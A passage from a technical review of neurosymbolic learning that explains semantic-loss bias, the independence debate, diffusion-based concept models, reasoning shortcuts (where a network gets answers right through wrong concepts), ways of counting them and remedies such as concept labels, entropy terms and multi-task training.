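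The Libra loss preserves the ratio of 1.5 in the example, but that ratio came from the random start and is not evidence for either assignment. The final values of 0.57 and 0.38 are therefore not degrees of belief. The benefit of keeping the ratio fixed is limited to leaving B available if later examples favour it.

### When other examples correct the choice

Zombori and colleagues tested this by comparing the usual loss with the Libra loss on two training examples that share one input. The first example accepts A or B and the second accepts A or C, so only A fits both. The network started with much higher probabilities for B and C than for A. With three possible answers, it learned A under both losses, though it generally took longer under the usual loss. Under the usual loss, it failed to learn A in 6 of 30 trials with ten possible answers and in all 10 trials with a hundred, while under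 the Libra loss it reliably learned A.

Suppose A has a probability of 0.001 and B and C share the rest equally. The first example raises B's score by about 0.5, and the second lowers it by almost exactly as much. Both examples raise A's score, but only by 0.001 each. Together they are enough to identify A as the answer, but the model is slow to learn it because each increase is scaled by A's small probability.

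A larger test used ten examples and a hundred possible answers. The right answer was acceptable in all ten examples, and each of ten wrong answers was acceptable in nine. Over 1,000 random starts, the Libra loss averaged 95.5% accuracy, while the usual loss did very poorly. A simpler loss that pushes toward equal probability on all acceptable answers reached 79.7%.

On realistic data the advantage is smaller and less uniform. On CIFAR-10 photographs with wrong labels added, the Libra loss overfitted easily, and Zombori and colleagues had to add a weight that shrinks as the network comes close to fitting an example. They also trained a small language model to write database rules, where several different rules can be correct for the same fact. On five versions of the task, the probability of writing an acceptable rule was between 0.87 and 0.98 with the Libra loss and between 0.32 and 0.83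 with the usual loss. The probability of writing a forbidden rule was lower with the Libra loss in three versions and higher in two.

### The dispute over independence

Van Krieken and colleagues had attributed the bias to the assumption of independent outputs. Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires disagree and argue that it comes from a "truncated" semantic loss, which trains only on examples that satisfy the rule. The full loss, in their account, also includes examples that break the rule and adds −log(1 − probability that the rule holds) for each.

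Their experiment represents each light by an MNIST image, a 1 for "on" and a 0 for "off". The network receives 3,200 pairs with a label for whether the rule holds, and never learns which digit is which. They compared three set-ups, averaging over repeated runs:

- With a softmax over the four combinations, a single output took most of the probability for all three allowed cases.
- With independent outputs and both kinds of example, the network recognised almost every digit.
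- With independent outputs and no rule-breaking examples, it answered "both off" for everything, even for two ones.

The last result is the endpoint that the calculation with r and g predicts. The second result suggests that independence is not the cause of the problem, which is true in this task.

It is more doubtful that the 2024 paper used the wrong loss. Semantic loss, as Xu and colleagues introduced it, has no term for violations. The formulation by van Krieken and colleagues also lets the rule depend on an example's label, so a pair labelled "rule broken" has the opposite rule. The two sides disagree mainly about the data. If a rule holds for every possible input, such as the rule that no digit is both a 3 and an 8, nobody can supply an example that breaks it.

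Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires add that, when some data are labelled, semantic loss only supplements the ordinary loss, so an analysis of semantic loss alone does not apply. This objection is fair when the labels provide information about the undecided statement. But in the hidden-6 experiments, the other nine digits had labels, and training with semantic loss still converged on "not P".

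Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues replied in July 2025 with *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, which accepts the experimental result but disputes what it shows. A pair that breaks the traffic-light rule must be two 1s, so labelling the pair as a violation effectively labels both digits. Once the network recognises a 1, it can infer that the other digit is a 0 in any pair that contains a 1 and satisfies the rule. The examples therefore determine every digit, so a model that becomes certain is justified in its certainty.

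They then changed the rule so that the label records whether the two digits differ. Both kinds of example are present, so the loss is no longer truncated, but a network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 also gets every label right. All 20 runs with independent outputs learned to predict the labels, but in 11 of them the network had swapped the digits with high confidence. A network whose probabilities reflected the ambiguity between the two readings would give each digit a 50% chance of being a 1. With independent outputs, this would also give each label a 50% chance, so the network can't represent its uncertainty about the digits and still predict the labels.

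More pairs of the same kind cannot correct a swapped network, since it already fits them perfectly. Labels on individual digits can, but they work best early in training. Suppose the network treats all zeros alike and all ones alike. To move gradually from the swapped reading to the correct one, it must pass a point where it gives zeros and ones the same probability of being a 1. At that point, it gives pairs of different digits their correct label with a probability of at most 50%. Digit labels added after training have to outweigh this worse fit to the pairs, whereas labels present from the start only have to favor the correct reading before the network settles on either one.

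The two sides also argue about what independent outputs can express. Karlsson Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires point out that languages such as DeepProbLog can build any distribution from independent random choices and fixed rules. For the traffic light, one could add an independent coin toss and define red as "heads" and green as "tails". The lights would then depend on each other, with each on half the time and never both at once. Van Krieken and colleagues agree, but note that this requires changing the program, which users normally keep fixed.

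Van Krieken and colleagues prove that, for a fixed program, independent outputs can represent uncertainty between several readings only if those readings are exactly the completions of some implicant. This happens, for example, when the label depends only on the first digit and the second can be anything. They think such programs have little practical meaning.

### Representing dependence

The softmax over four combinations failed even on the easy traffic-light task, although it does not assume independence. Van Krieken and colleagues attribute this to its design, which has separate outputs for "0 then 1" and "1 then 0" and does not encode that both involve the same digits. They also tested an autoregressive model, which predicts one digit and then predicts the other given the first. They trained each model with semantic loss and with an "even-target" loss, which aims for equal probability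 on every assignment that fits the label. The table gives, in percent, label accuracy, digit accuracy and calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence in its digits and its accuracy.

| Model | Loss | Traffic lights: labels | Digits | Calibration error | Different digits: labels | Digits | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | semantic | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.2 | 99.8 | 45.0 | 55.0 |
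| Independent | even-target | 70.6 | 46.3 | 30.2 | 51.5 | 46.3 | 28.7 |
| Four outputs | semantic | 99.9 | 69.3 | 29.7 | 99.7 | 53.6 | 45.0 |
| Four outputs | even-target | 99.9 | 75.7 | 0.8 | 99.7 | 45.6 | 6.6 |
| Autoregressive | semantic | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 45.0 | 55.0 |
| Autoregressive | even-target | 99.8 | 88.8 | 15.0 | 99.9 | 51.0 | 10.2 |

On the ambiguous task, the autoregressive model with semantic loss is as overconfident as the independent one. It can represent uncertainty, but the loss does not reward it for doing so. The even-target loss reduces its calibration error from 55% to 10%. The same loss does not help the independent model, because the independent outputs closest to its target are 0.5 for every digit. A remedy for overconfidence therefore needs both a model that can represent uncertainty and a loss that preserves it.

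Van Krieken and colleagues conclude that a well-designed model can solve the first task and show uncertainty on the second. Their results support this only if the user changes the loss between tasks. The even-target loss lowers the autoregressive model's digit accuracy on the traffic lights by eleven points, presumably because it keeps pushing the model towards an even split after the examples have determined the answer. A user who does not know in advance whether a task is ambiguous cannot tell which loss to choose.

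Larger problems have too many combinations for a model to have one output for each. One option is to average several independent models. For example, averaging one model for "only red" with one for "only green" can represent an even split between the lights. Van Krieken and colleagues show that two models are enough to connect all the solutions of a rule, but that the number needed to represent every possible belief can grow exponentially with the number of statements.

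In *Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) introduce dependence between concepts in stages. Their model begins with every concept hidden. At each stage it predicts all the hidden concepts independently, reveals some of them, and uses those to predict the rest. For a pair of different digits, it can reveal the first as a 0 or a 1 with equal probability and then choose the opposite for the second. Predictions within a stage are independent, so existing methods for calculating with rules still apply, but the concepts in the finished assignment can depend on each other. The training loss has three terms, which reward correct answers, recovery of hidden concepts, and spreading probability over different assignments.

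They tested the model on two digit-sum tasks designed to leave some digits ambiguous, and on a driving task in which a network identifies objects in a dashcam image and rules determine what the car may do. The table compares the model with semantic loss on the digit tasks and with DeepProbLog on the driving task, both with independent outputs. The driving results are F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms, and the other figures are percentages.

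| Task | Model | Answers | Concepts | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST Half | independent | 99.6 | 42.9 | 70.6 |
| MNIST Half | diffusion | 99.1 | 71.2 | 4.6 |
| MNIST Even-Odd | independent | 97.4 | 0.3 | 82.2 |
| MNIST Even-Odd | diffusion | 98.3 | 20.3 | 2.6 |
| Driving | independent | 63.7 | 10.4 | 38.9 |
| Driving | diffusion | 61.7 | 18.5 | 18.9 |

The answers are about equally good, but the confidence in the concepts is far more realistic. On the driving task, however, an ensemble of independent models had a slightly lower calibration error, at 16.0%.

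Much of the improvement on digits depends on the third term of the loss. For the digit figures in the table, this term rewards spreading probability only over assignments consistent with the known answer, while for the driving figures it rewards spreading probability over all assignments. When van Krieken and colleagues used the all-assignments version on the digit tasks, calibration error rose to 37.9% on MNIST Half and 20.9% on Even-Odd, and concept accuracy on Even-Odd fell to 0.4%. The version restricted to consistent assignments performs better but requires a compact circuit for the rule, which is not always available. They also found that the weights of the three terms were critical to performance.

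The diffusion model's added complexity need not make it less accurate on hard problems. In one task, the network estimates a weight for each square of a 30-by-30 map, and a standard algorithm then finds the route with the lowest total weight. The diffusion model found 97.4% of the routes, compared with 93.7% for the best earlier method. On sums of two 15-digit numbers it reached 77.3%, about the same as a comparable method with independent outputs. Van Krieken and colleagues expected no gain there because the sums leave no uncertainty about the digits for the model to represent.

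## Reasoning shortcuts, where the rule holds but the concepts are wrong

A network trained with a loss that penalises breaking a rule can still break it on a new input. Some researchers therefore build the rule into the network's output, so that every prediction satisfies it. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) lists two such designs, MultiplexNet and semantic probabilistic layers, among those that apply the rule in use as well as in training. Both prevent violations, but when several assignments satisfy the rule, it doesn't determine which one the network should predict.

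### Output layers that cannot break a rule

MultiplexNet (Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues, 2022) takes a rule written as a list of alternatives joined by "or". The network produces one output for each alternative, transformed so that it always satisfies that alternative, and a learned selector picks among them. For the rule about sixes, one output makes P false and the other makes Q true. The selector has to choose between the two, as do the "or" weights of Li and colleagues.

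Semantic probabilistic layers, which Ahmed, Teso and colleagues introduced in the same year, give every forbidden assignment a probability of zero and rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. The full method can also represent dependence between outputs, but the simplest version, with independent outputs, is enough to show what happens to the unlabelled 6 with p = 0.7 and q = 0.01.

| Assignment | Before | After |
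|---|---|---|
| P and Q both true | 0.007 | 0.023 |
| P and Q both false | 0.297 | 0.967 |
| P false, Q true | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| P true, Q false (forbidden) | 0.693 | 0 |

The rule now holds with certainty, and the network gives the vacuous assignment a probability of about 97%. "Both true" becomes more probable than "both false" only if p + q is greater than 1, the same threshold as for semantic loss.

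Because the guarantee makes the rule hold whatever the network's parameters are, the rule's loss is always −log 1 = 0, and the network learns nothing from an unlabelled image. It can learn if another statement about the same image has a label. For example, if someone labelled the turned image as a 9, only "both true" would remain possible, and the loss on that label would push Q's score up with a strength of 0.97, compared with 0.02 for the unlabelled image under semantic loss.

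Neurosymbolic predictors have labels for their answers but not for their concepts. In many of them, the reasoning layer enforces the rules exactly, so an answer that contradicts the concepts has a probability of zero. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, an introduction by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), points out that this guarantee holds even when the concepts are wrong. If the network reads a 1 and a 2 as a 0 and a 3, the predictor still adds correctly and answers 3.

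### Definition

Marconato and colleagues (2023) define a reasoning shortcut as a distribution over concepts that reaches the maximum likelihood on the training set but differs from the true distribution. The likelihood is the probability the model gives to the training answers. When the likelihood is at its maximum, the loss cannot fall further, so neither longer training nor more examples of the same kind will correct the concepts.

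The 2026 introduction by Marconato and colleagues restates the definition in terms of mappings. Let g be the list of true concepts in an input, α(g) the list that the network reads, and β the function that computes the answer from a list of concepts. If the network reads every input with the same true concepts in the same way, α is a reasoning shortcut when

- α(g) differs from g for at least one g;
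- the network is able to implement α;
- β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in the training data.

This version also covers a network that reads every training combination correctly and fails only on combinations that training left out.

The standard example is a car that must stop unless there is a green light, no red light and no pedestrian. Suppose the network reads every pedestrian as a red light. The car still stops for pedestrians, and its decision is correct for all eight combinations of the three concepts, so even a training set containing every combination could not reveal the error.

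A network can also satisfy a rule vacuously, for example by never answering "6", but its errors show up when it is tested on labelled sixes. A reasoning shortcut can occur even when the rule is not an implication, and it gives the right answer, so only labels on the concepts can expose it directly. Deterministic bias differs from a reasoning shortcut because it can occur when the concepts are correct.

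Marconato and colleagues argue that the dual-variable method of Li and colleagues "does not directly address" reasoning shortcuts, because it spreads probability over all concepts that satisfy the rule. That reason is doubtful, since the weights in an "or" converge to a single literal whenever one literal has the lowest loss. But the conclusion follows from the method's first theorem, which implies that every satisfying assignment has zero loss.

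### Four sums with three solutions

A small addition task from *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) shows how a shortcut arises. The task uses images of the digits 0 to 4 and four kinds of training example: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The network receives the images and the totals but no digit labels. We assume that it classifies each image separately and assigns the same value to all images of a digit.

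Let a, b, c, d and e be its readings of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The examples then give four equations:

a + a = 0, a + b = 1, c + d = 5, c + e = 6.

From the first two, a = 0 and b = 1. The other two leave c open. Since e can be at most 4, c must be at least 2, and each of the remaining values determines d and e:

- c = 2 gives d = 3 and e = 4;
- c = 3 gives d = 2 and e = 3;
- c = 4 gives d = 1 and e = 2.

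| Mapping | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total for 2 and 3 | Total for 2 and 4 | Total for 0 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 read as 3 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 read as 4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 |

All three mappings give the correct total for every training example. If the four sums are equally common, both shortcuts mislabel half of the images. The last column shows how to exclude them. Adding the example 0 + 2 = 2 gives a + c = 2, so c = 2, d = 3 and e = 4, which leaves only the intended mapping. Adding more examples of 2 + 3 = 5, however many, would not exclude either shortcut.

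The number of mappings that satisfy the rule also depends on how many concepts are available. A network with outputs for all ten digits could read 2 as 0, 1 or 5 as well, which makes six mappings instead of three.

### How many shortcuts a task has

Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, give a formula for the number of deterministic mappings that fit a task, meaning those that turn each list of true concepts into one definite list. It applies when the network can implement any mapping and every combination of concepts occurs in training. If nᵧ different lists of concepts lead to the answer y, the network can read each of them as any of the nᵧ without changing the answer. That makes nᵧ to the power nᵧ possibilities for this answer, and the total is their product:

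number of fitting mappings = Πᵧ nᵧ^nᵧ.

One of the mappings that fit is the intended one, and the rest are shortcuts. The car's "go" has one list of concepts and its "stop" has seven, so 1 × 7⁷ = 823,543 mappings fit. For the parity of three bits, each of the two answers has four lists, so 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 mappings fit. The concepts are certain to be right only if every answer comes from a single list, which Marconato and colleagues note is rarely the case.

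The longer paper by Marconato and colleagues generalises the formula to incomplete data and restricted networks. It goes through the mappings that the network can implement and counts those that give the right answer on every combination in the training data. The count therefore depends on four conditions. In the four sums, a change to the rules, the data or the objective can exclude both shortcuts, while a less restricted architecture would add more:

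- **The rules.** If the network also had to predict products, 2 × 3 = 6 and 2 × 4 = 8 would exclude both shortcuts.
- **The training data.** The single example 0 + 2 = 2 excludes both.
- **The training objective.** A loss that also required different digits to have different readings would exclude both, because one shortcut reads 2 and 4 alike and the other reads 1 and 3 alike.
- **The architecture.** A network that reads each image separately has three mappings. If it read both images together, it could assign any pair with the right total, which would allow 1 × 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 mappings of the four training pairs.

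The number of mappings that fit the data can depend enormously on the architecture. For sums of two digits from 0 to 9, with all hundred pairs in the data, about 5 × 10⁷⁸ mappings fit if the network processes both images together, but only one fits if it applies the same digit classifier to each image. In the second case, 0 + 0 = 0, 1 + 1 = 2 and so on determine every digit.

Reading each digit separately does not always prevent shortcuts. In the earlier task of telling whether two digits differ, which is the parity of two bits, a single reader used for both can swap 0 and 1 without changing the answer. With three bits, the same swap reverses the parity, so the shortcut disappears. It returns if each position has its own reader, because two of the three readers can swap 0 and 1 and leave the parity unchanged.

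Switching from one neurosymbolic system to another neither removes deterministic shortcuts nor adds new ones. DeepProbLog, semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks may treat uncertain concepts differently, but once the concepts are certain, all three treat the same answers as correct.

The number of possible shortcuts does not determine how often training finds one, so Marconato and colleagues measured this by training these three systems, without separate reading, until each had produced 30 networks with a likelihood of at least 0.95. The training data contained every combination of concepts. On three-bit parity, all the networks learned shortcuts. On digit sums, shortcuts appeared in 96.7% of the networks for DeepProbLog, 82.9% for semantic loss and 100% for Logic Tensor Networks. Only one of some 10⁷⁸ mappings is right, so a random choice would practically never find it, but a few of the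 networks did. Networks tend to treat similar images alike, which presumably favours the intended mapping over most of the alternatives.

### When ruling out definite mappings is enough

A network can also mix shortcuts, for instance by splitting its probability between the intended mapping and another. If two deterministic mappings fit, they can be mixed in infinitely many ways. Marconato and colleagues prove that, for probabilistic methods, every optimal solution is a mixture of fitting deterministic mappings when inputs determine concepts and concepts determine answers. Removing all the deterministic shortcuts then leaves only the intended mapping.

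The 2026 introduction by Marconato and colleagues gives a more general theorem, first proved by Bortolotti and colleagues in 2025. If there are no deterministic shortcuts, every network that reaches the maximum likelihood has the right concepts, provided that four assumptions hold:

- the answer depends on the input only through the concepts;
- each input determines its concepts;
- each list of concepts determines a single answer;
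- the reasoning layer satisfies a condition called extremality.

Extremality means that splitting probability between concepts with different answers must lower the probability of the most likely answer. A network that gives 70% to "0 and 1" and 30% to "0 and 2" can give the total 1 a probability of only 70%. Without this condition, a network could fit the answers perfectly while still splitting its probability between different concepts, and the count of deterministic mappings would not include this case.

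According to Marconato and colleagues, extremality holds for probabilistic methods and for fuzzy operators built from t-norms, the standard family of fuzzy "and" operators. The Łukasiewicz operators belong to that family but appear to be an exception. With these operators, an even mixture of "both on" and "both off" gives each light a value of 0.5 and makes the traffic-light rule fully true, just as "both off" alone does. A zero count is therefore not enough for a system that uses them.

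The other assumptions can also fail in practice. For example, an image of a traffic light in fog does not determine the correct concepts. Marconato and colleagues show that if the rules permit several answers for the same concepts, there may be optimal solutions that are not mixtures of deterministic ones, and these may even be the only optimal solutions.

The theorem also concerns networks that fit the answers perfectly. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023) studied the case where the fit is imperfect and the same reader handles each of an input's k parts separately. According to the 2026 introduction, they require that k copies of one concept never give the same answer as k copies of another. Addition meets this condition because 2 + 2 and 3 + 3 have different totals, but the parity of two bits doesn't, because 0 and 0 have the same parity as 1 and 1.

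Under this condition, the concept error is at most on the order of the answer error raised to the power 1/k. This is because a reader that misreads a digit with probability ε misreads k copies of it in the same way with probability about εᵏ, and each such case gives a wrong answer. For pairs (k = 2), an answer error of 0.01% is therefore compatible with a concept error of around 1%, or more if the constant in the bound is large.

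Marconato and colleagues state this bound for any distribution of training data, which is too general. The four sums use addition and a single reader, but both shortcuts get every answer right while misreading half the images. The argument for the bound requires pairs of the same digit in the data, and 2 + 2 is not among the four sums.

### An impossibility result

Without restrictions on the network, accurate answers do not guarantee correct concepts. Yang and colleagues proved this in 2024, and the introduction by Marconato and colleagues presents the result using two measures of error. The label risk is the average negative log of the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. The concept risk is the same average for the true concepts.

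The theorem depends on the knowledge complexity of the rules, which is the average number of concept lists that an answer rules out. The complexity reaches its maximum, the total number of lists minus one, when every answer leaves exactly one list. If it is any lower, some network has zero label risk and arbitrarily high concept risk.

The digits from 0 to 4 form 25 ordered pairs. The four sums, 0, 1, 5 and 6, rule out 24, 23, 21 and 22 of these pairs respectively, an average of 22.5 if the sums are equally common. This is below the maximum of 24, so the theorem applies.

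Adding 0 + 2 = 2 lowers the average to 22.4, because the total 2 rules out only 22 pairs. By this measure the task becomes slightly more ambiguous, although the new example makes every digit identifiable for a network that reads images separately. The theorem assumes that the network can implement any mapping, so it does not apply to suitably restricted networks.

The unlimited concept risk also depends on using a logarithmic loss. A network that is certain of a wrong concept gives the true one a probability of zero, and −log 0 is infinite even if the error affects only one kind of image. The theorem therefore does not show that most concepts will be wrong. It also does not show that training will find such a network.

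He and Li (2025) relate the long-run concept error to how much the mappings that fit the data disagree. All three mappings that fit the four sums read 0 and 1 correctly, so perfect totals show that the network has learned those two digits, but not whether it has learned 2, 3 and 4.

### Symmetries and the cost of checking

Many shortcuts come from symmetries in the rules. Pedestrians and red lights have the same effect on the car's decision, so swapping the two concepts doesn't change it. Takemura and colleagues study such cases by treating the rules and examples as constraints on the mapping and checking whether exactly one mapping satisfies them. They mostly consider one-to-one mappings, in which the network uses each concept exactly once.

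Suppose the digits are 0 to 3 and the only examples are 0 + 3 = 3 and 1 + 2 = 3. A network can swap 0 with 3, swap 1 with 2, or exchange one pair for the other and still get both sums right. Altogether, eight one-to-one mappings fit the examples. The two examples have no digit in common, so fixing how the network reads 1 also fixes 2 but leaves 0 and 3 interchangeable.

One test for shortcuts is to try every swap of two concepts. Takemura and colleagues prove that a task without shortcuts always passes, but that some tasks with shortcuts pass too. For example, three symbols may be arranged in a circle, with the rules that the second follows the first and the third follows the second. The intended reading is 0, 1, 2, but 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 also satisfy both rules. No swap of two values turns one of these readings into another, because they differ by a rotation.

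The example also shows that linking all the concepts through shared rules is neither sufficient nor always necessary. The four sums link the digits into two separate groups, {0, 1} and {2, 3, 4}, but only the intended mapping is one-to-one. The two shortcuts they allow are not relabellings, since each gives two different digits the same reading.

Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a set of constraints excludes all shortcuts is coNP-complete. A proposed shortcut can be checked quickly by applying the rules to it, but confirming that none exists can require a search that grows exponentially with the number of concepts, and no known method avoids this in every case. They prove coNP-completeness by translating an arbitrary logical formula into a set of constraints that has a shortcut exactly when the formula can be satisfied. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, as hard as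 counting a formula's satisfying assignments. Finding the fewest extra constraints, chosen from a given list, that remove all shortcuts is NP-hard.

These results describe the worst case. In experiments with up to 21 concepts, Takemura and colleagues used a logic solver to list up to 10,000 mappings per task in about half a second.

| Task | Concepts read | Shortcuts, any mapping | Shortcuts, one-to-one |
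|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of two bits | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The four sums | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Sums of two even or two odd digits | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| Digit equations | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Driving, real images | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |
| Driving, synthetic images | 21 | at least 10,000 | at least 10,000 |
| Visual logic, CLE4EVR | 8 | at least 10,000 | 5,759 |
| Visual logic, Kandinsky | 8 | at least 10,000 | 3,455 |

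The last four rows need caution because the researchers used only two to eight invented examples as constraints for these tasks, and they cut the Kandinsky task from 18 concepts to 8. Additional examples can only remove mappings, so a count of zero would also hold for the full training data, but a count of 10,000 might shrink considerably.

### Reusing the concepts in a new task

High accuracy doesn't guarantee that the concepts are right, because in many tasks more than one mapping fits the rules, the data and the network. The scores for answers and concepts can then be far apart. Marconato and colleagues measured both with the F1 score. In the even-odd task, training covers only 16 of the 100 pairs of digits, each with two even or two odd digits. A network can swap even and odd digits and still get the totals right, because 4 and 8, for example, have the same total as 3 and 9. All the networks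 in the digit tasks below read each image separately.

| Task | System | Answers | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even-odd sums | DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Even-odd sums | Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Even-odd sums | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Products of a few digits | DeepProbLog | 100.0 | 37.6 |
| Products of a few digits | Semantic loss | 100.0 | 76.1 |
| Products of a few digits | Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 78.1 |
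| Driving, real images | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |

A fairly high average concept score can also be misleading. In the product task, the networks trained with semantic loss and with Logic Tensor Networks never recognised one of the digits. On the driving images, more accurate concepts went with worse decisions. A network trained directly on labelled concepts scored 60.3 for concepts but only 64.8 for the car's actions, although poor labels for the concepts behind left turns may have contributed.

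Networks that were equally accurate on one task can differ in accuracy on a new task that uses the same concepts under different rules. The table shows the results of applying the three mappings from the four sums to questions that were not in the training data.

| Mapping | 3 + 4 | 2 × 3 | 2 × 4 | Larger of 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 7 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 read as 3 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 2 |
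| 2 read as 4 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 2 |

All three networks scored 100% on the original task, but only the one with the intended mapping answers every new question correctly. Each shortcut gets one product right by accident, so success on a single new task is limited evidence. It rules out only the mappings that would have given a different answer.

In the driving example of Marconato and colleagues, the new task is to control an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights makes no mistakes under the ordinary rule, but under the new one it lets the ambulance drive on when there are people in the road.

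Formal verification might not catch the error. The introduction by Marconato and colleagues describes methods that prove properties such as "the vehicle always stops for a pedestrian", using a trained network to define what counts as a pedestrian. If that network has learned a shortcut, the proof can be valid and still not apply to real pedestrians.

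## Methods against reasoning shortcuts and how well they work

A remedy for reasoning shortcuts should leave the intended mapping as the only one that fits the task, and the network should then learn it. Theory mostly covers the first requirement. In several of the experiments below, the network failed to learn the intended mapping even though no other mapping fit the task.

The easiest remedy is an architecture that reads each object in the input separately. In the digit-sum test of Marconato and colleagues, where the training data contained every combination, this architecture reduced the share of networks with shortcuts from 83% or more to zero. It works only if the input can be split into objects. For a dashcam image, people or a detection program must first draw boxes around the cars and pedestrians, and any errors the program makes enter training. Reading objects separately is not enough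 when the data omit some combinations, so the digit networks below combine it with other remedies.

### Measuring shortcuts

In 2024, Bortolotti and colleagues released rsbench, a set of tasks and tools for studying reasoning shortcuts. The tasks cover digits, geometric patterns and driving. The counting tool, countrss, translates a task into a logical formula whose solutions correspond to the fitting mappings. An approximate solver then estimates how many solutions there are before anyone trains a network. According to the 2026 introduction by Marconato and colleagues, the translation assumes separate reading because the formula becomes far too large without it.

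rsbench measures a trained network's concept collapse, the extent to which the network merges different concepts. If there are m possible concepts and the network predicts only p of them, collapse is 1 − p/m. Both shortcuts in the four-sum task use four of the five digits, so their collapse is 0.2. A network that swaps two digits has a collapse of 0 even though it gets both wrong, so collapse should be reported with a score for correct concepts.

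Both scores require labelled concepts. Without them, one can train several networks and compare the concepts they predict. If the networks all give the right answers but disagree on the concepts, at least one has learned a shortcut. Agreement doesn't rule out a shortcut, since they may all have learned the same one.

### Labels, reconstruction and entropy

The most direct remedy is to label some concepts and add a cross-entropy loss for them. A few labels can determine how the network classifies many other concepts. The even-odd task in rsbench trains on the even sums 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8 and the odd sums 1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9. If the network classifies 4 correctly, the totals of 4 + 6 and 4 + 8 determine how it must classify 6 and 8. The 6 then determines 0, and the 8 determines 2. Likewise, a correct 9 determines all the other odd digits, so labels for 4 and 9 exclude all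 35 shortcuts.

Reconstruction needs no labels. A second network, the decoder, has to redraw the input from the concepts, which is difficult if the first network reads a 2 and a 4 as the same digit. The decoder also receives a description of the handwriting, since the digit alone does not determine the image. If this description also reveals the digit, the decoder can ignore the concepts. Even if it does not, reconstruction cannot detect a consistent exchange of digits. In the even-odd task, it excludes 34 of the 35 shortcuts but leaves the one that swaps 0 with 5, 1 with 6, 2 with 7, 3 with 8 and 4 with 9.

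An entropy term, which is simpler still, averages the network's predictions over many images and penalises an uneven spread across the concepts. With ten digits, the penalty is 0 if the network uses all of them equally and 1 − log 5/log 10 ≈ 0.30 if it uses only five equally. The swap uses all ten, so this term does not exclude it either. The term can also push the network away from correct predictions when some concepts are rare.

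Marconato and colleagues tested the three remedies on the even-odd task, with labels for every 4 and every 9. The table gives concept F1 scores in per cent.

| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Labels for 4 and 9 | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Reconstruction and labels | 1.9 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
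| Entropy and labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

The labels alone were not enough, although they should have been. The score is an average over ten digits, so a network that recognised only the two labelled digits would get about 20, close to the result for semantic loss. DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks scored almost zero, so they did not learn even the labelled digits, possibly because the researchers chose the training settings for the accuracy of the sums, which does not reward weighting the concept labels heavily.

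Adding the entropy term brought both systems close to the intended mapping. The labels had already removed the ambiguity, so the term probably helped by stopping the networks from merging digits early in training. Semantic loss benefited less. Marconato and colleagues point out that their version of it computes the answer with an extra neural layer, which can produce correct totals from poor concepts.

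Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, repeated the comparison with similar results. No single remedy exceeded 55%, but combining all three gave 98% for DeepProbLog, 95% for Logic Tensor Networks and 35% for semantic loss.

On the driving images, the entropy term raised DeepProbLog's score from 39.4 to 48.1 for concepts and from 71.4 to 72.1 for the car's actions. For some actions, however, the network still gave every scene the same list of concepts. Concept labels raised the concept score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2, and adding the entropy term to the labels changed little (61.7 and 68.3). Labelling also takes a lot of work. A network that processes the whole scene at once may be right on every labelled combination of concepts and wrong on the rest, so in the worst case someone has to label all the combinations.

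### Several tasks with the same concepts

A network that must solve two tasks with the same concepts can use only concept mappings that fit both. Marconato and colleagues trained networks on a few pairs of digits to predict the sum, the product or both. Concept scores were 0.0 with sums alone and between 37.6 and 78.1 with products alone. With both, they rose to 99.8 for DeepProbLog and semantic loss and 98.3 for Logic Tensor Networks. No other remedy without concept labels scored nearly as high in their experiments, but training on both tasks requires answers for the additional task.

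The second task also has to separate the concepts that the first one confuses. Marconato and colleagues' 2026 introduction uses the sums 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Suppose the network must also report whether the first digit is larger. It can still misread 2, 3, 4 and 5 as 1, 4, 3 and 6 and get every answer right, because 3 + 6 = 9, 4 + 1 = 5 and both comparisons come out the same.

They recommend products instead and incorrectly state that only the intended mapping then fits. Swapping 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 changes neither the sums nor the products, because addition and multiplication don't depend on order. The comparison task rules out this swap, so all three tasks together leave only the intended mapping. Counting the remaining mappings would have revealed the error, so it is worth doing before collecting answers for a new task.

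### Abductive learning

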